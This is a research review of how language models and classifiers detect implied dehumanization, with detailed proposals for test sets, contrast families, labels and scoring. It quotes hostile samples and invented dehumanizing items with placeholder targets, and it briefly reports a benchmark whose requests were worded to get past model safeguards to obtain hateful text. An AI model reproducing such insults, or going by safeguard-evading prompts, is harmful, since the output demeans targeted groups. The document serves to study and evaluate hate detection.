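Vidgen and colleagues provide better evidence that training data can teach a classifier to rely on vocabulary. Their first classifier, trained on eleven older datasets, classified 60% of the HateCheck sentences correctly. They then had annotators write entries to fool it, many of them slight edits that reversed the label, such as "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Since the edited and original versions share most of their words, a classifier can't separate them by vocabulary alone. After four rounds of this, accuracy on HateCheck rose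 to 95%. Some of the gain could come from having more data, or from the instructions to annotators, which targeted weaknesses that HateCheck also tests.

For prompted language models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) reports that GPT-4 consistently gave high hate scores to texts with anti-Muslim slurs. It suggests that one text would have scored lower without its slur, but didn't test this by removing it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes an emphatic but harmless text that looked hateful because of its strong negative words. In another text, the words "enjoy" and "facilities" led a model to interpret the scene as harmless and miss a malicious allusion to the persecution of a minority.

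*ImpScore* (2024) tests this more broadly with a program that scores how implicit a sentence is. GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's moderation tool recognized fewer hateful texts as the texts became more implicit. This held for the dataset with the dog joke and a collection of machine-written hate, but the pattern was less regular in a third dataset. More implicit texts probably contain fewer slurs and also require more inference, so the decline doesn't show which of the two caused the misses.

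### From the question to the insult

To recognize the dog joke as dehumanizing, a reader has to take several steps. The joke states the comparison and the ranking openly, but leaves the reader to work out the rest. A language model may not take the steps one at a time, but it could go wrong at any of them:

| What the reader has to recognize | What a model might do if it got no further |
|---|---|
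| The text compares a group's intelligence with a dog's | Treat it as a sincere question about animals |
| The answer ranks the dog higher | Call it an insult to the group's intelligence, which is derogation |
| Every person should rank above a dog, so the joke puts the group below other people | Assume that the writer is quoting the joke to criticize it |
| The writer means it | Understand the joke but choose another label |

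Su and colleagues tested this explanation most directly by giving models the missing step, but the sentence they added was itself hostile. Research on ordinary metaphors avoids that problem.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, gave seven open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, got an average of 90.7% right across five datasets. When the researchers replaced the metaphors with literal paraphrases, its accuracy fell to 86.4%. (The paper prints 92.1% and 85.9%, but each of those averages seems to leave out a dataset.)

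The model did worse when the metaphors were removed, which suggests that metaphors weren't the main difficulty. The researchers attribute the decline to reduced word overlap. In several of the datasets, the two original sentences differ by only a few words, so a model can often answer by comparing them. The paraphrases were longer and shared fewer words with the second sentence. However, another language model wrote the paraphrases and sometimes changed the meaning. For instance, it turned a fashion house's "muse" into someone who "worked as a model", which made the original answer wrong. These errors account for some of the decline.

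Qwen also got 90.5% on the one dataset made from naturally written sentences. So a large model can usually confirm what a metaphor implies when someone spells out the implication. Detecting dehumanization is harder because the model has to infer the implication itself.

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to write their own interpretations of metaphors. The answers often differed from the intended meaning. For example, one sentence joked that some monks "had the honor of a lawyer", mocking lawyers' honour. A model interpreted this as the monks "had the privilege of legal representation", which relies on something true of lawyers but not the quality the metaphor was about. A model could similarly misread the dog joke if it associated dogs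 with loyalty instead of with ranking below people.

In a second test, Ye and colleagues asked models for twenty substitutes for a word, once with its sentence and once without. The two lists often shared a word, which suggests that models rely on fixed associations. But a single shared word counted as a full match, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't show that models ignore context.

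They also changed the grammar of sentences that each contained a metaphor and asked whether the models could still detect it. One change replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong kind, which turned "The council appealed by case stated" into "The council complainant by case stated". Here is the share of metaphors that three of the models detected:

| Model | Original sentence | Wrong kind of word | All words shuffled |
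|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.7% | 43.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 36.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.7% | 46.4% | 12.2% |

All three detected more metaphors when the grammar was slightly broken. They may have treated an odd sentence as a sign of a metaphor, which would make a dehumanizing metaphor in a well-formed sentence harder to detect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could make the substitution in only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences, and those may have been easier to begin with.

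These experiments show that models can reach the right answer about a metaphor for the wrong reasons. None of the experiments used dehumanizing texts, so they don't measure how often a failed inference causes a model to miss dehumanization.

### Familiar metaphors

People have described immigration as a "wave" so often that the word hardly seems like a metaphor. Hart suggested that human readers don't notice familiar metaphors, and a model might similarly treat them as literal.

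The low detection rates for the original sentences fit this idea. The linguists classify "appealed" as a metaphor, but few readers would notice it. But Ye and colleagues didn't compare detection rates for familiar and new metaphors, so something else about these sentences may have made them hard to detect.

Language models can predict to some extent which metaphors people find familiar. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of 687 English and Italian metaphors with ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The models' familiarity ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's. Their ratings of how easy a metaphor is to understand matched more closely, but agreement was worse for metaphors that depend heavily on the senses or movement. This is at best indirect evidence that classifiers miss familiar metaphors,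 because a model that can rate a metaphor's familiarity doesn't necessarily overlook familiar metaphors when classifying a post.

Of the explanations considered here, the idea that models miss metaphors because they are familiar has the least support. In Mendelsohn and Budak's results, GPT-4o tagged the familiar water metaphors much better than the vermin ones. Their prompt named water as a category, which may have led the model to tag words it would otherwise have taken literally. But if a prompt can remove the obstacle that easily, familiarity can't be much of an obstacle.

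### Missing context

Some texts don't contain enough information for anyone to classify them. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of a forum post that refers to "Newslime". A reader has to know that Gavin Newsom was governor of California to see that the writer is comparing him to slime. In other texts, the writer describes someone else insulting people. The researchers didn't count these as dehumanizing, but an excerpt may not show whether the writer is reporting an insult or making one.

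Hashtags caused similar difficulties in the pandemic tweets. Vidgen and colleagues found that a tweet might refer to people only as "they" or "these" and identify them in a hashtag. The researchers replaced common hashtags with neutral topic labels so that annotators could tell whom a tweet was about without relying on the hashtag's hostility. They also found only 116 tweets of counter-speech among the 20,000, so a classifier has few examples from which to learn how people quote an insult to reject it.

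*Latent Hatred* (2021) gives a rough idea of how much context matters for implicit hate. The researchers read 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier, based on BERT, had missed. Fifteen contained coded symbols, such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names. Nineteen depended on the relation between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white", which implies he is likeable because he is white. Only seven were highly metaphorical, including one about a "mongrel future".

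A model needs outside knowledge to understand the coded symbols, but it has to infer the connection in "I like him and he's white". Missing knowledge and missed inferences therefore both contribute to the misses, and metaphor contributes less. However, these numbers cover only the tweets that an old classifier missed, with no matching count for the tweets it caught. Metaphors may be a small share of the misses only because they were a small share of the tweets.

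Researchers still usually test implicit hate detection one post at a time. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) proposes having a language model write background information about each post and giving it to the classifier. This could help with "Newslime". It wouldn't help much with the dog joke, because the only background a reader needs is the common belief that people rank above dogs.

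### A different threshold

A model may also interpret an insult correctly but label it as something milder. New evidence for this comes from Sachdeva and Boudol, who built one scale of hatefulness from human ratings and another from the ratings of nine models. The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models' threshold for calling a comment dehumanizing, relative to their thresholds for the milder questions, was much higher than people's.

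So models and people largely agree about which comments are worse, but not about when to use the word "dehumanize". The models also answered this question inconsistently. Its five possible answers should represent steadily stronger judgments, but they didn't line up in order of hatefulness. The questions about violence and genocide had the same problem. These results don't separate stated from implied dehumanization, but they show that a "no" can reflect how a model uses a word rather than a failure to notice hostility.

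The earlier test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this explanation too. With the few-shot prompt, Claude labelled most of the dehumanizing texts it missed "subtle", although it may have noticed only their hostility. It also seems to have found fewer of the dehumanizing texts when Saffari and colleagues let it answer "derogation" instead, but they also changed the examples in the prompt.

A failed inference explains the missed dog joke better than a high threshold does. The model that missed it was either Claude or Mistral, and both flagged most of the hateful texts with the zero-shot prompt. A model with such a low threshold should have flagged the joke if it had inferred its implied meaning. The model caught the joke only with the explanation prompt, which didn't lower the threshold in general. The published scores imply that both models flagged far fewer texts with that prompt than with the zero-shot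 one if only "blatant" answers count as flags, and roughly as many if "subtle" answers count too.

The prompt asked for the label before the explanation. Language models write their answers in order, so the explanation could not have affected the label unless the model had already explained its answer for another group in the same text. The instruction to explain may have been enough to change the answer. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri saw something similar when they added a description of the reasoning steps to their prompt. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 61.0% to 81.5%, even though its answers could be only five tokens long, too short to write out any reasoning. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B gained less than a percentage point.

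One joke isn't enough to show why classifiers miss implied dehumanization, especially since a model missed the monkey text only with the explanation prompt. A better test would first ask the model what the joke implies about the [TARGET], then ask for a label. If the model gave the right implication but still answered "not dehumanizing", the problem would be its threshold or its definition of dehumanization.

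## How to build a test set that includes implied cases

A model can miss an implied comparison because it doesn't infer the meaning, or because it applies the label "dehumanization" only to harsher texts. To tell which, researchers need a test set that contains implied cases and marks them as implied, and no dataset described so far does this for dehumanization. Most of the techniques already exist, usually for hate speech in general. The procedure below combines them with some new steps. Steps without a source are untested suggestions.

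### Define the cells

The smallest useful test gives separate scores for four categories: stated animal comparisons, implied animal comparisons, stated denials of agency and implied denials of agency. If the test also covers comparisons with machines and denials of warmth or civility, these need their own scores. If they were grouped with denials of agency, a model could score well by detecting rudeness, which is the problem with the trait-denial scores of Assenmacher and colleagues.

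The closest published precedent is the functional test, which checks one ability at a time using short texts with a clear correct label. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests for hate speech in *HateCheck*. They drew up a list of 59 abilities from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, then kept those for which they could write clear cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them.

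One of the hateful tests covers stated dehumanization, as in "[IDENTITY] are a pest", and another covers "implicit derogation". Scoring the two separately reveals a gap that a single overall score would hide. In December 2020, Perspective flagged 98.6% of the stated dehumanization but only 85.0% of the implicit derogation. Two BERT models that the researchers fine-tuned on older datasets each did about 20 percentage points worse on the implicit test.

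The implicit test mixes "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo", which implies that people are animals, with "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]", which expresses only contempt, so its score doesn't measure how well a model detects implied animal comparisons. None of the 29 tests is about agency.

Annotators also need a rule for separating stated cases from implied ones. One option is to ask them what the text calls the people, or what human ability it says they lack. The case is stated if they can answer by copying words from the text, as with "brainless sheep", and implied if they have to supply the answer themselves, as with "scurry across the border". The dog joke is harder to place because an annotator could copy the words about dogs being smarter. It belongs with the implied cases, because those words compare intelligence without stating that the group is less than human. The instructions should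 include a few borderline examples like this.

### Collect texts without relying on animal words

Engelmann and colleagues collected their texts partly by searching for animal words, but such a search can't find comparisons that never name an animal. Searching for posts that resemble a template avoids this problem but favours posts as openly worded as the template. It therefore makes sense to use several searches and record which one found each text, so that researchers can see if a model does well only on the texts from one search.

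Searching replies for objections such as "they're not animals", or Harriet Harman's "people, not insects", could lead back to implied cases, in posts that contain no animal words. This method would over-represent posts that upset someone enough to reply, and would miss insults that everyone in a forum agrees with.

Researchers should also read some posts chosen at random, to see what their searches miss. Random sampling alone would find too few implied cases to build the whole test set. If 1% of posts about a group are dehumanizing and a tenth of those are implied, 10,000 posts would contain about ten implied cases.

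The last method is to have people write new texts. In adversarial collection, people try to write texts that a model mislabels. Vidgen and colleagues used this method to build the dataset that contains the dog joke. Annotators typed a text and saw at once how a classifier labelled it. After each of four rounds, the researchers trained a new classifier on the collected texts, so the old tricks worked less well. The share of texts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last.

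Some of the researchers' problems would arise in any similar project. Annotators kept reusing patterns such as "[IDENTITY] are [negative attribute]", which a classifier soon learns, so the researchers banned templates. A classifier could also learn individual annotators' habits, and its performance dropped on texts by people whose work wasn't in the training data. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from such people. Only 5% to 7% of the hateful entries were dehumanizing in each round that recorded the type of hate, so a new project should assign writers to particular cells instead of hoping that they fill them all.

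Adversarial texts also make the model they were written to fool look worse than its competitors, because the writers looked only for that model's weaknesses. Writers should test their texts against a recent model, since tricks that fooled a 2020 classifier may be easy for current models to catch. Some of the texts should come from people who wrote without feedback from any model, and those texts should be scored separately.

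### Write families of contrasting items

A model that flags "[TARGETS] are vermin" may have recognized the comparison, or it may flag every text that mentions vermin. Even a good collection can't show which, but contrast sets can help. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of texts close to an original text, each with its own correct label. Röttger and colleagues built their harmless texts this way, changing as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants".

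Here is an invented family for animal comparisons:

| Role | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Stated insult | "[TARGETS] are vermin." | Dehumanizing, stated |
| Implied version | "Leave out one crumb and you'll have [TARGETS] in the walls." | Dehumanizing, implied |
| Literal animal sentence | "The [TARGETS] next door helped us get the mice out of our walls." | Not dehumanizing |
| Praise | "The [TARGETS] on the rescue team are lions." | Not dehumanizing |
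| Counter-speech | "People don't get 'in the walls'. Stop talking about [TARGETS] like that." | Not dehumanizing |
| Quotation | "The councillor said we'd soon have '[TARGETS] in the walls'." | The councillor dehumanizes, the writer doesn't |
| Derogation | "[TARGETS] are the worst neighbours I've ever had." | Hostile, but not dehumanizing |

The implied version contains no animal word or swearing, so a reader has to know that mice come for crumbs and live in walls. The literal sentence mentions the group, mice and walls, so a model that relies on those words will wrongly flag it. Replacing "[TARGETS]" with "mice" in the implied version gives an even closer contrast, because changing that one word removes the dehumanization.

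The derogation item matters because texts of this kind made up most of the false alarms in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result at telling dehumanization from other hate. A test whose harmless items are all friendly or neutral would miss that weakness. The quotation needs two labels, one for whether anyone in the text dehumanizes the group and one for whether the writer does, because a moderator might want to remove the councillor's own post but keep a news report about it.

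A family for agency needs different controls:

| Role | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Stated denial | "[TARGETS] can't make their own decisions." | Dehumanizing, stated |
| Implied denial | "Don't ask the [TARGETS] what they want. Ask whoever looks after them." | Dehumanizing, implied |
| Kindly worded denial | "The [TARGETS] are lovely people, but somebody kind should choose for them." | Dehumanizing, implied |
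| Accurate report of victims | "Officials moved the [TARGETS] without asking what they wanted." | Not dehumanizing |
| One person's incapacity | "The [TARGET] patient is unconscious, so ask her sister what she'd want." | Not dehumanizing |
| Counter-speech | "'Ask whoever looks after them'? The [TARGETS] are adults. Ask them." | Not dehumanizing |
| Quotation | "The minister said there was no point asking the [TARGETS] what they wanted." | The minister dehumanizes, the writer doesn't |
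| Derogation | "I can't stand the way [TARGETS] run their meetings." | Hostile, but not dehumanizing |

The people in the accurate report have no control over what happens, but the sentence blames the officials and doesn't suggest that the people couldn't have answered. A model that flags it is probably responding to powerlessness. The kindly worded denial tests for the opposite mistake, passing a text because it sounds friendly. The derogation item is hostile but describes people who run things, so a model that flags it as a denial of agency is responding to tone. [TARGETS] has to stand for a group of adults in every sentence, because the implied denial would be harmless advice if it were about toddlers.

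The stated and implied versions in a family differ in length and vocabulary as well as in how openly they dehumanize, so researchers need many families before they can attribute a gap in a model's results to the implied wording.

Families also allow a stricter score. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* calls a model consistent on a set only if it labels every item correctly. If a model gets 90% of single items right and its errors are random, it will get all seven items right in only about 48% of families (0.9⁷). A program that flags everything will never get a whole family right, although its F1 might be fairly high.

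The pairs in an existing dataset may not be close enough for this purpose. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite hateful texts as non-toxic ones, producing more than 8,000 pairs. They wanted to keep the content while removing the hateful style. A successful rewrite could turn a stated insult into a polite denial of agency, so someone would have to check the "non-hate" texts before using them as controls.

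### Label the target, the words and the inference

A yes-or-no label can't show whether a model was right for the right reason. Each text needs several labels, shown here for the sentence about crumbs:

- **Target:** [TARGETS]. A model may notice the comparison but apply it to the wrong people.
- **Span:** "in the walls". These words carry the comparison, and marking them lets someone else check whether it is stated or implied.
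- **Content and wording:** an animal comparison, implied. These labels put the text in its cell.
- **Stance:** the writer endorses the comparison. This label separates an insult from a quotation or an objection.
- **Inference:** mice and rats come for crumbs and live in walls, so [TARGETS] are like mice or rats, and people should get rid of them.

Assenmacher and colleagues marked targets and spans, and other researchers have written out the inference. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), each of the 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets in *Latent Hatred* comes with an "implied statement" giving its underlying meaning in plain words. Su and colleagues went further and recorded the unstated premise, the general rule and the hostile conclusion behind each of their arguments.

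Annotators should write down what a text implies before they see what its author intended. If most of them independently write that the [TARGETS] are like mice, the text implies that comparison. If they write something else, the text may be too vague, and a model shouldn't lose points for missing a meaning that people can't find either. Researchers who ask a model what a text implies before asking for a label can also use the written inferences as an answer key.

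Subtle texts often fail this kind of check. Three annotators read 500 of Su and colleagues' arguments and the vaguer versions of each. At least two of the three could identify the target group in 99.8% of the original arguments, 75.6% of the texts with coded names and 68.0% of those with hidden hostility. The annotators also agreed less about whether the most subtle texts were hateful.

### Keep disagreement as a share

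Researchers usually handle disagreement between annotators by taking the majority's answer or dropping the text. Röttger and colleagues kept a case only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label. They also removed every case built from the same template as a disputed one, which left 3,728 of 3,901 cases. This rule is sensible for statements like "[IDENTITY] are scum", but it would discard many of the implied cases the test is meant to cover.

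Annotator agreement tends to fall as texts become more realistic. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.815 in Vidgen and colleagues' second round, then fell to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two, when annotators based their texts on real hateful posts and wrote subtler abuse.

The test set can instead record the share of annotators who said yes, as Mendelsohn and Budak did for metaphors. They then scored models at nine cut-offs, ranging from at least 10% of annotators calling a text metaphorical to at least 90%. Suppose at least 30% of annotators see dehumanization in 160 of the texts in an implied cell, and at least 70% see it in 80. If a model finds 96 of the 160 and 64 of the 80, its recall is 60% at the lower cut-off and 80% at the higher one, so it is better at finding the cases that most annotators notice.

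If the model gives a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can compare it with the share directly:

error = average of (model's probability − share of annotators)²

For a text with a share of 0.625, a probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.076, while a probability of 0.6 gives less than 0.001.

The objection to using shares is that they may blur the concept. A share of 50% could mean that a text is ambiguous, or that half the annotators think every insult is dehumanizing. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, most people called the comment that swears at an immigrant dehumanizing, though it seems to be plain derogation. They were probably confusing insults with dehumanization, and a model that matched their share would repeat that mistake.

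This objection is a good reason to ask annotators narrower questions than whether a text is "dehumanizing". They can say whether the text compares people to an animal, whether it implies that those people can't decide for themselves, and whether the writer agrees with either idea. Researchers can settle disputes about the definition with a written rule, then keep any remaining disagreement about how to read the text. The rule won't separate these two kinds of disagreement perfectly, but a pilot with trained annotators would help. If the trained annotators agree with each other far more than the crowd workers do, the instructions are probably unclear.

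Shares also require more annotators, because three annotators allow only four possible values. With eight, a text on which the public is evenly split would still get a share below 25% or above 75% about 7% of the time.

### Score each cell and each group

The main result should be recall for each cell, with the false-alarm rate for each type of control beside it. Here are invented results for a test with 200 texts in each cell:

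| Cell | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal comparison, stated | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Animal comparison, implied | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| Denial of agency, stated | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69–80% |
| Denial of agency, implied | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24–37% |

The overall recall is 65%, which doesn't describe any of the four cells well.

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. They are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when the sample is small or the recall is close to 100%. For a recall of p on n texts, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is:

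(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 71–87% with 100 texts and 76–84% with 400. So 100 texts per cell are enough to reveal a large weakness but not to rank two similar models. A test needs about 200 texts per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% for stated cases to 80% for implied ones.

These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but texts built from one template aren't. The stated dehumanization test in *HateCheck* has 140 cases, or 20 sentences for each of seven groups. If a model always gave the seven versions of a sentence the same answer, the test would provide no more information than 20 cases. The interval around a recall of 80% would then be 58–92%, instead of 73–86%. To allow for this, researchers can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole families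 instead of single texts.

Templates are useful for comparing target groups, though, because only the group's name changes, so nothing else in the text can explain a difference in accuracy. Röttger and colleagues found that one of their BERT models was right on 34.9% of these cases when they mentioned women, but on 69% to 74% when they mentioned any of the other six groups.

This swapping works less well for implied cases. Almost any group's name fits the sentence about crumbs, but the text in which monkeys are frightening because they are so [TARGET] relies on an old comparison that people have made only about some groups. Researchers should score texts like this separately for the groups they fit. For every group, they should divide the misses by the number of dehumanizing texts and the false alarms by the number of other texts. They also need enough texts for each group. Spreading a cell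 of 200 across ten groups leaves 20 for each, which again gives an interval of 58–92% around a recall of 80%.

### Recalculate precision for real posts

Recall for a cell carries over to other settings if the texts are similar, but precision also depends on how common dehumanization is. In its best test at distinguishing dehumanizing texts from other hateful ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 92% of the dehumanizing texts and wrongly flagged about 35% of the others. Half the texts were dehumanizing, so its precision was 72%.

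Suppose someone used it on 1,000 hateful posts, 100 of them dehumanizing. It would correctly flag 92 of those and wrongly flag 315 of the other 900. Precision would be 92 / 407, or 22.6%, and a moderator would read more than three false alarms for every real case. Raising precision back to 72% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 35% to about 4%.

The formula for any share s of dehumanizing texts is:

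precision = recall × s / (recall × s + false-alarm rate × (1 − s))

It assumes that the mix of other texts stays the same. A classifier would raise more false alarms on a forum full of derogation than on one full of threats to leave the country or complaints about the weather, so anyone planning to use one should estimate both the share of dehumanizing posts and the mix of other posts from a random sample of the posts it will handle.

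### Keep the test out of training data

A model can score well on a published test because it saw the texts and their labels in training. The dataset with the dog joke became public several years before Saffari and colleagues used it. Claude's accuracy was near chance when given no examples, which suggests it hadn't memorized the labels, but a newer model might have.

The safest protection is to keep part of the test private and compare a model's scores on the private and public parts. A much higher score on the public part would suggest leakage. All the items in a family should stay in the same part, or a model could learn the answer to one from another. Private texts may leak when someone sends them to a company's model, so researchers should check how the company uses its customers' data and replace the private part from time to time.

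Leakage can also happen through the design of a test. Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and *HateCheck* tests similar weaknesses. Only 21 texts appeared in both datasets when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation. But the classifier had been trained on the same kinds of problem, so its 95% accuracy on *HateCheck* may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

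Passing the test, even when no test cases have leaked into training, shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses the test covers. Röttger and colleagues warn against treating a good result as proof of general ability and recommend testing on real posts as well.

### Check texts and labels that a model wrote

Language models could fill the cells with little effort, but many newer models refuse. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,836 requests to each of nine models. Many of the requests were worded to get around the models' safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 20B wrote nothing hateful, while Mistral 7B wrote 1,253 hateful texts. A synthetic test set may therefore reflect the style of whichever models comply.

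Models also don't always write the test case they were asked for. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains functional tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, some from translated templates and some written by a language model. When native speakers checked 400 of the model's sentences, only 72% met every quality criterion. The most common failure was that a sentence didn't test what it was supposed to. On this criterion, where 1 is a perfect score, the average was 0.47 in Indonesian and 0.70 in Thai. In a test set that separates stated from implied cases, such errors would put stated insults among the implied ones and make the tested models look better than they are.

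Synthetic texts can still be realistic. Su and colleagues mixed 155 of their synthetic texts with 155 real posts, and annotators could tell which were which only 57.1% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to use a model for drafts, as long as people check every one and record which model wrote it, so that no model is tested on texts it wrote.

Using a model to label the texts is riskier. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels on an older set of machine-written texts. The model labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 was 95.9% for texts about Christians but 75.4% for texts about Asian people. If a test set used these labels as its answer key, a classifier could seem biased against a group just because the labels for that group were less accurate.

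### Rewrite the families for each language

Functional tests don't translate word for word. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a harmless second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Ng and colleagues had native speakers and local experts check the translations and choose which groups to include in each country.

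Implied comparisons need even more adaptation. The sentence about crumbs works only if readers expect mice in their walls. A translator could start from the written inference, that these people are pests who come for food, and write a new sentence that leads local readers to it. The new sentence wouldn't match the English item exactly, so a difference in recall between two languages might come from the sentences rather than the model.

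Some weaknesses recur across languages. In *SEAHateCheck*, models that Ng and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned did worst on counter-speech. The models tested included OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, which had the best overall scores. Perspective also did badly on counter-speech in English in 2020, correctly accepting fewer than one in five such texts. Counter-speech therefore belongs in every family, whatever the language. Ng and colleagues didn't include posts that mix two languages, which are common in Southeast Asia and may help people avoid detection.

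### Protect the annotators

The people who build such a test spend weeks reading and writing insults. Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on annotators' well-being, trained a team of 20, and paid them £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage. A small team is easier to look after, but each person sees more abuse and has more influence on the labels.

Annotators usually need to see the real names of groups, because an implied insult may depend on a stereotype about one of them. Masking names in the published examples therefore protects only readers. Short shifts would help annotators, as would letting them skip a text or stop without losing pay. Mixing the harmless controls in with the insults also gives them some relief.

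Members of a target group may recognize implied insults that others miss, so their labels are valuable, but reading hundreds of insults about themselves may hurt them more. They should be able to choose which groups they read about. Researchers should record how many members of each group took part, because if nobody from the group has checked a cell, some of its "no" answers may come from people who didn't understand the insult.
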